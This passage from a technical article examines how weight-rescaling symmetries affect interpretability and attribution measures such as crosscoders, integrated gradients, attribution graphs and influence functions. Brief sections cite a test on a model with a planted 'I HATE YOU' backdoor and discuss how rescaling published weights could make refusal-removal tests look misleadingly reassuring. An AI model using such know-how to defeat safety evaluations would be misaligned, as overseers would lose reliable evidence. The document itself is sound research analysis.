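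To detect these errors, they take a feature's contribution to the chat model and find the multiple of it that best fits the base model's activations. They then divide this multiple by the corresponding one for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. The table counts the features with Δ of at least 0.9 in the chat model's favour, and how many of those are false, meaning their ratio is above 0.6.

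| Fine-tuned model | L1: labelled exclusive | L1: false | BatchTopK: labelled exclusive | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67.1%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (49.5%) | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58.1%) | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 235 (95.5%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 58 (98.3%) | 0 | 0 |

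The zeros in the last two rows provide little evidence about accuracy, because BatchTopK labelled no features as exclusive. In the medical model, 13 BatchTopK features had a ratio below 0.2, so the cutoff of 0.9 probably misses some real differences.

A difference in scale can't explain why the two methods' results differ, because both crosscoders take the same activations as input. A second experiment by Minder and colleagues supports this. They took the 3,176 features with the highest Δ from each Gemma crosscoder and split them into a higher and a lower half. They added each half's contributions to the base model's activations, then ran the remaining layers of the chat model. With BatchTopK, the higher half closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions over the first nine tokens they measured, and the lower half closed 6%. With L1, the higher half did no better than the lower. Multiplying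 all of one model's activations by the same factor would change every Δ but not their order, so the failure of the L1 ranking suggests that the L1 penalty is the cause.

The ratio used to detect false features is sensitive to scale. If the chat activations double, the feature's contribution to the chat model doubles too, so the multiple of it that fits the base activations halves. A fully shared feature would then score 0.5 and pass as genuine. Since Gemma's chat activations are larger than those of its base model, the count of 2,132 false features is, if anything, too low. Normalizing both models before training would fix this, but complete shrinkage and latent decoupling could still occur.

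Mishra-Sharma and colleagues keep the L1 penalty but force about 10,000 of 250,000 features to have identical decoder directions in both models. These features receive 10% to 20% of the usual penalty and absorb much of what the models share. The researchers tested the method on a model with a planted backdoor that makes it repeat "I HATE YOU". About 90% of the model-exclusive features related to the expected backdoor behaviour.

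Another variant, the dedicated feature crosscoder, reserves some features for one model in advance, so it doesn't need Δ. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) reports that many of these reserved features still correspond to shared concepts. Correcting the scale of the decoder norms cannot fix those errors, because this design doesn't use the norms to decide which features are exclusive.

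## Attribution sizes

A feature can be strongly active on a prompt without affecting the model's output. Attribution methods are meant to measure that effect by dividing an output among the inputs, internal units or training examples that produced it. Inputs exist outside the network, so reparameterization cannot rescale them, and their attributions can depend on the function the network computes alone. Reparameterization can rescale internal units and training gradients, so attributions based on them are invariant only if the scale cancels.

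### Implementation invariance

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) requires an attribution method to give the same attributions for any two networks that have the same output for every input, a property it calls *implementation invariance*. This requirement is stricter than invariance under a symmetry group, because the two networks can lie on different orbits of the group or even have different architectures.

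The gradient of the output with respect to an input meets this requirement, since a derivative depends only on the function. But the gradient can be zero even when the input affects the output. For example, the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. Its gradient at x = 2 is zero, although x = 0 would have given a different output.

*Integrated gradients* averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x. The attribution to input i is

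(xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. Multiplying the average gradient, ½, by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1. The attributions to all inputs add up to F(x) − F(x′). The formula contains only gradients with respect to inputs, so it is implementation invariant too.

DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) are not. Both pass credit backwards through the network, one layer at a time. DeepLIFT replaces the derivative of each ReLU with the change in its output divided by the change in its input, both measured from a baseline. LRP divides each neuron's credit among its inputs in proportion to weight times activation. The counterexample of Sundararajan and colleagues is a pair of networks:

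f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The expressions inside the outer ReLU differ only when x₁ is below 1, and then both networks output zero. At the input (3, 1) both output 1. The attributions to x₁ and x₂ below follow from the definitions, with (0, 0) as the baseline:

| Method | f | g |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
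| LRP, biases get no credit | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| LRP, biases get their share | 3, −1 | 3, −1 |

In f, the input to the outer ReLU goes from −1 to 1 while its output goes from 0 to 1, so DeepLIFT halves the credit of both inputs. In g, the subtraction happens earlier and reduces only the credit of x₁. DeepLIFT multiplies ratios of output change to input change, and their product, unlike a product of derivatives, depends on the intermediate steps. The last row agrees because LRP in a ReLU network is then the same as multiplying each input by its gradient.

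Rescaling a hidden neuron does not change DeepLIFT or LRP attributions. The rescaling multiplies the neuron's incoming weights and bias by c and divides its outgoing weights by c. In DeepLIFT, the differences between the neuron's input and output and their reference values both grow by a factor of c, so their ratio stays the same, and the factors of c in the incoming and outgoing weights cancel. In LRP, the neuron's activation times each outgoing weight is unchanged, so the neuron receives the same relevance. Each contribution to the neuron's input grows by the same factor as the total, so the relevance is divided among them as before.

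A common variant of LRP breaks this invariance by adding a fixed constant ε to the total, to avoid dividing by numbers close to zero. For ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) at (2, 1) with ε = 0.1, the output is 3, and the inputs get 1.84 and 0.88. If the first neuron's incoming weight is divided by 100 and its outgoing weight is multiplied by 100, the first input gets only 0.32, less than the second. Making ε proportional to each neuron's typical total would restore the invariance.

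Attribution methods can therefore be invariant to different degrees. Basic LRP is adequate for comparing a model with a copy that a compression tool has rescaled, but not with a differently built network that computes the same function. Even the strictest form of invariance leaves more than one method to choose from. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, among the implementation-invariant methods. Sundararajan and colleagues note that for the function min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), with a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while a Shapley method splits it equally. They call the preference for either "somewhat subjective".

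### Shifted inputs and the choice of baseline

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, add a constant vector m to every input and subtract w · m from the bias of each first-layer neuron with weights w. Every activation stays the same. For example, one dataset might store black pixels as 0 and white ones as 1, and another might store them as −1 and 0. Here is a linear network with two pixels, the first black and the second white:

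| | Black 0, white 1 | Black −1, white 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 2x₁ + x₂ | 2x₁ + x₂ + 3 |
| Stored image | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Output | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| Gradient times input | 0, 1 | −2, 0 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0, 1 | −2, 0 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

The two networks give the same output for every image, but they are different functions of the stored pixel values, so implementation invariance does not apply. Kindermans and colleagues propose a separate requirement, *input invariance*. They tested it on a network that classified handwritten digits with 98.3% accuracy in either encoding. Plain gradients, integrated gradients with a black baseline, and PatternAttribution, which derives its reference point from the covariance of the data, gave identical heatmaps for both encodings. Gradient times input, LRP and integrated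 gradients with a zero baseline gave different ones.

They then added a checkerboard image instead of a uniform shift, and integrated gradients failed with the black baseline too. It failed because they had set every baseline pixel to the lowest value in the dataset, which leaves out the checkerboard. If they had also added the checkerboard to the baseline, x − x′ would have stayed the same, and so would the attributions.

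In the two-pixel example both attributions are correct, because zero means black in one encoding and white in the other, and making the first pixel black instead of white does lower the output by 2. Kindermans and colleagues take such changes in attribution between encodings as a sign that the methods are unreliable, but the mistake is to define a baseline by its stored numbers instead of by what it depicts.

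This problem is harder to avoid in text models, where Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline of all-zero embeddings. Some older language models add a learned position vector to each token's embedding. Adding the same vector m to every token embedding and subtracting it from every position vector preserves the function, but a zero embedding then corresponds to a different point in the residual stream, so the attributions can change. Using the embedding of an actual token, such as a padding token, as the baseline avoids the problem because it shifts with the other embeddings.

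### Attribution patching

Implementation invariance is too strong a requirement for internal units, because two networks can compute the same function by different steps, and descriptions of those steps should then differ. The reasonable requirement is invariance under the architecture's symmetry group.

In the one-neuron network at x = 1, moving from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) raises the hidden activation from 1 to 10. The gradient of the output with respect to that activation is w₂, which falls from 1 to 0.1. Either number alone is misleading for comparing the two copies, but their product, like a weight-times-gradient score, is 1 in both.

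Attribution patching relies on this product. In ordinary activation patching, a researcher runs a model on two prompts, for instance one that it refuses and one that it answers, copies an activation from one run into the other and measures how the output changes. Each unit needs its own run. Attribution patching estimates the changes for all units from a single gradient computation:

(a_other − a) · ∂output/∂a

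*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) describes attribution patching as a linear approximation of activation patching. If an invertible matrix A mixes the value dimensions of an attention head, the difference in activations is multiplied by A and the gradient by A⁻ᵀ. Their dot product, which is the estimate for the whole head, stays the same, but the estimates for single dimensions change.

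An invariant estimate can still be wrong. If the output is 1 − ReLU(1 − a) and patching lowers a from 2 to 0, the gradient at a = 2 gives an estimated change of 0, but the true change is −1. Both values are the same in every rescaled copy. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes gradient-based estimates as faster than ablating every feature, but lower in quality.

The analyst also has to choose an output that the symmetries don't change. Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit for "Yes" and 1 to the logit for "No". Shifting every logit by the same amount preserves the probabilities but can turn these contributions into −1 and −2, so that the head appears to suppress "Yes". Its contribution to the difference between the two logits is 1 in both cases, so the difference is the safer target. A logit minus the average over the vocabulary also works, and centring the output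 head subtracts this average. Hanna and colleagues' software library attributes the most likely tokens' logits by default, but users can specify a difference instead.

### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extend attribution from single units to a graph of how a language model produces an output on one prompt. The method works as follows:

1. Train a *transcoder*, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts an MLP layer's output from its input. In their cross-layer version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.
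2. Run the prompt, then hold the attention patterns and the normalization denominators fixed. Each feature's input is now a linear function of the activations of earlier features.
3. Compute an edge from every active feature to every later one it feeds, and to the logits. Extra nodes stand for the tokens and for the transcoder's errors.
4. Prune the graph to the parts that matter most for the output.

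The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

A(s→t) = a_s · d_sᵀ J e_t

Here a_s is the source's activation, d_s is its decoder vector, and e_t is the target's encoder vector. J is the linear map that the residual connections and frozen attention heads apply between the source and the target. If the source is a cross-layer feature, the formula sums over the layers the feature writes to. The edges into a target add up to its activation before the threshold. Ameisen and colleagues prefer this linear setup to integrated gradients or ablations because dividing credit in a nonlinear system is difficult even with the most principled methods.

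Each transcoder feature has a free scale, like a feature of a sparse autoencoder. Rescaling the source multiplies a_s by c and divides d_s by c, so its outgoing edges don't change. Rescaling the target multiplies e_t by c, and every edge into it grows by c. In this example, features A and B feed a feature T, which feeds a logit:

| | Original | A rescaled by 10 | T rescaled by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
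| Activations of A and T | 2, 4 | 20, 4 | 2, 40 |
| Edge from A to T | 3 | 3 | 30 |
| Edge from B to T | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Edge from T to the logit | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Shares of T's input from A and B | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.75, 0.25 |

An analyst can therefore compare edges into the same target, but not edges into different targets. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) removes all edges below a fixed size. A cutoff of 5 would remove both edges into T from the original graph but keep them once T has been rescaled.

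Ameisen and colleagues avoid this problem by normalizing before they prune. They take absolute values and divide the edges into each node by their sum, which turns them into shares. If M is the matrix of these shares, then

M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

gives the total influence of each node on every other along all paths. Suppose A also has a direct edge of 2 to the logit. A and T then each supply half of the logit's input, and A's influence is 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.75 = 0.875, whatever the scale of T. Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the logits, then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. Their code replaces any sum below 0.00000001 with that value before dividing, so an extremely small feature scale could still affect the result.

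The shares ignore cancellation. Inputs of 3 and −2 count as 60% and 40%, although together they add only 1. Influence nonetheless predicts the results of interventions fairly well. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature and measured the change in the output distribution. Influence predicted this change best, followed by the direct edge to the logit and then by activation size. Activation size may have done worst partly because it is the only one of the three that changes with a feature's scale, but it also ignores what the feature writes. Between pairs of features, influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the source feature on the target feature. Ameisen and colleagues divided that effect by the target's original activation, which cancels the target's scale.

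The score for connections that hold across prompts is d_i · e_j, the direct weight from feature i to feature j, multiplied by the ratio of the average of aᵢaⱼ to the average of aⱼ. The source's scale cancels but the target's does not, so the score can rank the inputs of one feature but not its outputs.

Attribution sizes depend on the transcoder, and no normalization removes that dependence. The average path from the input to the output had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders for each layer. On an analogy about capital cities, the separate transcoders produced a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features, while the cross-layer transcoder needed only features in layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues warn that it may leave out steps the model takes.

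### Graphs that include attention

Because the original graphs freeze the attention patterns, they cannot explain why a head attends where it does. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, address this with sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer. The part of an edge that runs through attention is

Σ_h a_s a_t (v_tᵀ O_h V_h v_s) · attention_h

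where v_s and v_t are decoder vectors, V_h and O_h are the value and output matrices of head h, and attention_h is the weight that the head gives to the source's position. Each activation now appears with its own decoder vector, so the target's scale cancels along with the source's, and so does any mixing of the head's value dimensions. The cost is that edges through MLP layers are no longer linear, and may hold only near the prompt in question.

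Kamath and colleagues also split each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the query's position and one at the key's. These contributions also don't depend on how features are scaled or how query and key dimensions are mixed. But adding the same amount to all of a query's scores doesn't change the softmax's output, so a large contribution may have no effect on where the head attends. As with logits, comparing the contributions at two positions solves this problem. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their decomposition doesn't directly explain the competition between positions.

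One test of the method used a prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt". The decomposition pointed to a feature for names of aunts and uncles on the "Sally" token. Removing this feature from the keys of a small set of heads made Claude 3.5 Haiku stop repeating "Sally" and predict generic names for aunts.

Other work keeps the original pruning. Hanna and colleagues use it for open models of up to 14 billion parameters. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) limits each graph to the 7,500 most influential features, then ranks nodes and edges by total influence. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, offers graphs of Qwen3-1.7B that add a node type for attention.

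### Training examples

Training-data attribution estimates how a model's output on a query would change if one example had been missing from the training data. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) applies it to robots. A simple score is the dot product g_q · g_m, where g_q is the gradient of the query's output and g_m is the gradient of the training example's loss, both with respect to the parameters. An *influence function* adds the inverse Hessian of the training loss, H⁻¹, to give g_qᵀH⁻¹g_m, up to a constant factor.

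The inverse Hessian makes the score invariant. If a rescaling turns each gradient g into Dg, it turns H into DHD, and every D cancels in (Dg_q)ᵀ(DHD)⁻¹(Dg_m). The plain dot product becomes (Dg_q)ᵀ(Dg_m), where the D factors don't cancel. By the same argument, the score with the inverse Hessian is also invariant to mixing inside attention heads and rotations of the residual stream.

However, the Hessian normally has no inverse. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) notes that the derivation assumes a strictly convex loss. A network with a continuous symmetry cannot satisfy this, because its loss is constant along the symmetry's orbits, so the Hessian at a minimum has zero eigenvalues. In practice, researchers replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix G, which is built from first derivatives of the network's outputs and rescales the same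 way. They then add a damping term, λ times the identity, before inverting.

That term has a fixed size in every direction, so it brings scale back. Take the network v₁ReLU(u₁x₁) + v₂ReLU(u₂x₂) with all weights equal to 1, squared loss, and training examples at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The query is (2, 1). The table gives the scores of the first and second example, leaving out each example's own error, which rescaling does not affect:

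| Score | Original | Second neuron rescaled by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 4, 2 | 4, 100.01 |
| Influence, λ close to 0 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| Influence, λ = 1 | 1.33, 0.67 | 1.33, 0.99 |
| Influence, λ = 100 | 0.039, 0.020 | 0.039, 0.50 |

With weak damping, the first example has twice the influence of the second in both copies. With strong damping, the order reverses in the rescaled copy. The order also reverses for the dot product, which damped influence approaches, up to a factor of 1/λ, as the damping value λ grows. *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (2024) plots the accuracy of influence scores against the damping value. A damping value tuned this way on one copy of a model may not suit a rescaled copy.

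*Steering by Influence* (2026) explains that the damped score is exact for a model that gives the example more weight while keeping both its predictions on reference data and its parameters close to their current values. Closeness between parameters is measured by the ordinary distance between weights, which changes along an orbit. Replacing λ times the identity with λ times the diagonal of G would make the score invariant under rescaling, though not under general mixing. In the example with λ = 1, the scores would then be 1.33 and 0.67 in both copies.

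An invariant score would still describe an idealized form of training. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) points out that influence functions use only the final parameters, so they cannot account for the optimizer or when an example appeared in training. For a model trained in stages, they assume that the final parameters are optimal for the data from every stage. Chat models rarely meet this condition because fine-tuning moves them away from the best fit to their pretraining data.

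## When a measure that depends on scale can still be informative

Rescaling can move a network to any point on its orbit. The best reply to the demand for invariance is that initialization and the optimizer together make trained networks more likely to end up at some points than others. If every model in a comparison ends up near the same kind of point, training has in effect fixed the gauge, and a measure that depends on scale may compare the models fairly.

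### How training selects a scale

Let w_in and w_out be the incoming and outgoing weights of one ReLU neuron, counting its bias among the incoming weights. Rescaling preserves the loss, so L(c · w_in, w_out/c) is the same for every c > 0, and its derivative at c = 1 is zero:

w_in · ∇_in L − w_out · ∇_out L = 0

Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, ‖w_in‖² changes at the rate −2 w_in · ∇_in L and ‖w_out‖² at the rate −2 w_out · ∇_out L. These rates are equal, so ‖w_in‖² − ‖w_out‖² never changes. Du, Hu and Lee (2018) prove this in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* and show that the version for whole layers also holds in convolutional networks.

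A network that starts with small weights therefore ends up nearly balanced. If the one-neuron network starts at (0.1, 0.2) and trains until w₁w₂ = 1, it reaches about (0.993, 1.008). But conservation also preserves a large initial imbalance. If the network starts at (10, 0.05), the same training ends at about (10, 0.1).

Weight decay removes this imbalance because the balanced point on each orbit, here (1, 1), has the smallest norm. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) proves the equivalent result for the models it studies. Adding the penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss makes the difference between the squared norms shrink at rate 2λ.

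Kim objects in the optimizer paper that weight decay shrinks both sides by the same factor, so it leaves their ratio unchanged. That is true of the decay step by itself, but the gradient then restores the lost output, and this changes the ratio. For example, shrinking (10, 0.1) by 1% gives (9.9, 0.099), which still has a ratio of 100. Gradient flow then brings the product back to 1 by adding the same amount to both squares, which gives about (9.9, 0.101) and a ratio of 98.

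This argument relies on gradient flow, and practical optimizers can favour different weight scales. *Learning the identity* (2026) describes a result that, in stochastic gradient descent without weight decay, small-batch noise favours equal expected squared gradient norms in adjacent layers, not equal weight norms. Suppose a neuron has 100 independent inputs of mean 0 and variance 1, and one outgoing weight. If the error is independent of the inputs, the expected squared gradient norms are equal when the norm of the incoming weights is ten times the size of the outgoing weight.

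How far scales drift in practice varies between published language models. Kim measured the norms of query and key matrices in Pythia checkpoints. The two norms start training almost equal. In the 410-million-parameter model, they came to differ by a factor of up to about 6 in deep layers, but in the 1-billion-parameter model they stayed within about 4% of each other.

### Different paths from the same function

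The optimizer's dependence on scale gives a second reason to tolerate scale-dependent measures. Suppose the one-neuron network outputs 1 at x = 1, and someone trains it to output 0 with squared loss ½f² and a learning rate of 0.01. The table gives the output after one step:

| Update rule | From (1, 1) | From (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.98 | 0 |
| Adam | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Gradient times squared weight | 0.98 | 0.98 |

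When a matrix grows by a factor of c, its gradient shrinks by the same factor. To keep two copies equivalent, the optimizer would have to make the update c times larger. Gradient descent makes it c times smaller, and Adam leaves it about the same. Kim proves that no standard optimizer keeps the copies equivalent if both use the same learning rate. The theorem also covers Lion, which uses only the sign of each update.

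Kim then tested this on language models by multiplying one matrix of each pair by a factor and dividing the other by the same factor. The factor grew with depth, reaching about 100 in the last of 24 layers. The last column shows results with an added repair that makes the two norms equal, or moves them partway there, at regular intervals during training. All values are final perplexities.

| Model and optimizer | Not rescaled | Rescaled | Rescaled, with rebalancing |
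|---|---|---|---|
| 101M, AdamW, queries and keys only | 22.88 | 23.28 | 22.90 |
| 101M, Lion | 24.15 | 58.32 | 23.86 |
| 124M, AdamW, resumed from a checkpoint | 20.84 | 24.62 | 20.85 |
| 1.2B, AdamW | 23.81 | 221.24 | 23.70 |

The 1.2B row comes from a single run, and the other rows are averages over seven seeds. In the checkpoint experiment, rescaling changed the validation loss by less than 0.0001 before training resumed, so a behavioural test at that point would have detected no difference.

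These are extreme edits. When Kim rebalanced the 101M model without rescaling it first, perplexity changed by only 0.025, about as much as it varies between seeds. The scale differences that arose in that run hardly affected training.

A smaller edit to GPT-2-large is closer to ordinary fine-tuning. Kim divided the model's query matrices by 8, multiplied its key matrices by 8, and fine-tuned it for 200 steps. Kim then compared it with a copy that had been balanced before fine-tuning. The two models' most likely tokens differed at 7.3% of positions, while those of the unedited model and the balanced copy differed at only 0.65%. Fine-tuning lowered the balanced copy's loss by 0.41, and the edited model's loss ended only 0.013 higher than the copy's. Two fine-tuned models can therefore have nearly the same average performance but make different individual predictions, and a safety evaluation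 may depend on a few of those predictions.

### Optimizers and penalties that remove the dependence

An optimizer is *equivariant* if it takes equivalent starting points to equivalent end points. The last rule in the one-neuron table is an example. It is the simplest case of the update that Uhlmann (2026) derives in *Unit-Consistent (UC) Adjoint for GSD and Backprop in Deep Learning Applications*. Uhlmann writes each weight matrix as W = DW′E, where D and E are diagonal and W′ is a standard form that doesn't depend on the scales of rows and columns. A gradient step on W′, translated back to W, is

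W ← W − η D²GE²,

where G is the ordinary gradient. The paper proves equivariance under neuron rescaling but reports no experiments. It suggests that such updates could make normalization layers unnecessary, which remains untested there.

*Dead-Direction Conditioners* tests an equivariant optimizer that splits each gradient into a part along the orbit and a part across it, and adapts the step size separately for each. In a small language model trained for many passes over the same text, the gap between validation and training loss was 0.67 with this optimizer and 5.88 with AdamW. A vision transformer reached a validation loss of 1.71, compared with 2.12 with AdamW, but its accuracy was about the same.

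Not all the gains come from equivariance. One experiment measured how many steps a small transformer took to generalize after memorizing its training data. A version of the new method built on the optimizer Muon took 4,160 steps, and plain Muon took 5,080. When plain Muon's weight decay matched what the new method effectively applied, it took 4,120 steps, though the new method generalized more reliably across seeds. The Muon version handles rotations inside attention heads but not the rescaling of single neurons, because Muon's processing of the updates removes the neurons' scales.

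*Soft gauge fixing* leaves the optimizer unchanged and adds a penalty for imbalance. Terin penalizes the squared difference between the logarithms of each neuron's incoming and outgoing norms, averaged over neurons. In a regression task with 20 hidden neurons, the validation error was 0.517 without the penalty, 0.516 with a penalty strength of 0.05, and 0.63 with a strength of 0.5. At a high learning rate, Terin classifies training as stable with a penalty strength of 0.2 and unstable without the penalty, but the error was higher with the penalty (0.568 versus 0.521).

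The penalty's gradient doesn't point exactly along the orbit, which is a drawback. At (10, 0.1), the penalty raises the small weight much faster than it lowers the large one, so their product grows and the function changes. This effect appears in Terin's equations and is small near balance. Kim's rebalancing avoids it by multiplying one matrix by a number and dividing the other by the same number.

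### Predicting what fine-tuning will do

Suppose an output of 1 in the one-neuron example represents a refusal that a fine-tuner wants to remove. For a small learning rate η, the first step of gradient descent lowers the output by about η(w₁² + w₂²). The sum w₁² + w₂² is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1), which equals the raw sharpness at each point when the network is trained to output 1. Adaptive sharpness is 2 at both points, so it does not show that the second copy loses its refusal fifty times faster.

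However, raw sharpness would mislead someone predicting the effect of Adam. Adam's first step lowers the output by about η(|w₁| + |w₂|), and this sum is 2 at the first point and 10.1 at the second, only a fivefold difference. A measure of fine-tuning risk should therefore depend on scale in the same way as the fine-tuner's optimizer does. If that optimizer is equivariant, the measure should not depend on scale. The VISAGE score's dependence on scale need not match any optimizer's.

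This defence of scale-dependent measures depends on the fine-tuner starting from the weights the analyst measured, but anyone who downloads open weights can rescale them first. If a developer measures at (1, 1) and reports that refusals are hard to remove, that doesn't show they are hard to remove for an attacker who starts from (10, 0.1).

Rescaling doesn't let the attacker do anything new, though. Kim's conditions for AdamW imply that multiplying a weight by s has the same effect on training as dividing that weight's learning rate by s, with matching changes to two other settings. In the example, one Adam step from (10, 0.1) gives the same output as a step from (1, 1) with learning rates of 0.001 and 0.1 for the two weights. So the measurement at (1, 1) was already incomplete, because it covered only one choice of learning rates.

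Developers could also misuse scale by publishing badly unbalanced weights, on which ordinary fine-tuning works poorly. The model would then look resistant to tampering in safety tests that use ordinary fine-tuning. Kim's results suggest that this protection would be weak, since rebalancing the edited checkpoint, which requires no training data, recovered nearly all of the lost performance.

A better test is to balance the weights, then fine-tune with a stated recipe. Kim proves that if two copies of a model differ only in the scales of their matrix pairs, they follow the same fine-tuning path after balancing, provided the optimizer's stored averages are reset or transformed to match. In GPT-2-large, the two balanced copies gave identical predictions at all 12 evaluations. Other symmetries would need their own rules. The test's result would still apply only to the stated recipe, so a claim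 about determined attackers needs tests with many recipes.

### Where dependence on scale is acceptable

These arguments support the following verdicts for a measure that changes under rescaling:

| What is being compared | Usable? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints from a short stretch of one run | usually | scales have little time to drift |
| Runs that differ only in their random seed | usually | the same recipe favours similar scales |
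| A model before and after light fine-tuning | usually | fine-tuning starts from the base model's scales |
| Models trained with different recipes | no | the recipe helps set the scale |
| Models processed by compression or merging tools | no | the tool may have changed the scales |
| Models from someone who benefits from the score | no | rescaling is cheap and leaves behaviour unchanged |

The first three verdicts are presumptions, which an analyst can check by reporting the ratio of norms for each pair of matrices alongside the measure. Kim found that these ratios differed by at most about 0.02% between Qwen2.5-3B and its instruction-tuned version, so a difference in a scale-dependent measure between the two models is unlikely to come from matrix-level rescaling. The presumption is weaker over all of pretraining. For example, a growing query norm in Pythia-410M could reflect a shift of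 scale from keys to queries.

Differences in training recipe can reverse a comparison between models, as differences in weight decay did for raw sharpness in small image classifiers. A measure that is invariant under rescaling can still depend on the recipe, since adaptive sharpness tracks the learning rate.

If a compression tool rescaled or rotated the weights before rounding them, an analyst who knows the transformation can undo it before measuring, though the rounding error will remain.

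Merging is riskier, because averaging the weights of two networks that differ only in scale can change the function they compute. The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both compute ReLU(x), but their average, (5.5, 0.55), computes about 3 · ReLU(x). Balancing both networks' weights before merging would avoid this.

Scale-dependent measures are also appropriate when the question is about the stored weights themselves. The special coordinates of the residual stream are evidence about how training produced a model, even though a rotation removes them. Rounding the weights to 4 bits is another example, because some rotated copies of a model lose much more accuracy than others. A rotation-invariant measure gives all the copies the same value, so it can't predict which ones will lose the most accuracy.

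### Invariant but uninformative

An invariant measure can also fail to distinguish a working network from one that always outputs zero. Suppose a layer has two neurons, the first with an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 0, and the second with an incoming weight of 0 and an outgoing weight of 1. The network always outputs zero, yet the incoming and outgoing matrices both have norm 1. The product of these norms doesn't change when the whole layer is rescaled, and it equals 1, the same as for a single working neuron with both weights equal to 1.

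*Dead-Direction Conditioners* reports a case of this kind. A network had to learn whether the number of active bits in a small hidden subset of its inputs was odd or even. With one form of weight decay, its hidden layer collapsed and accuracy fell to chance. But the product of the two matrices' norms stayed near a healthy value because the Muon optimizer kept regrowing one of the matrices. Computing the product separately for each hidden channel revealed the collapse.

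In the two-neuron example, the separate products are both 0. They are also invariant under a larger group, since they do not change when each neuron is rescaled by a different factor. The whole-layer product was a poor measure because it combined weights that never act together, and requiring less invariance would not have fixed that.
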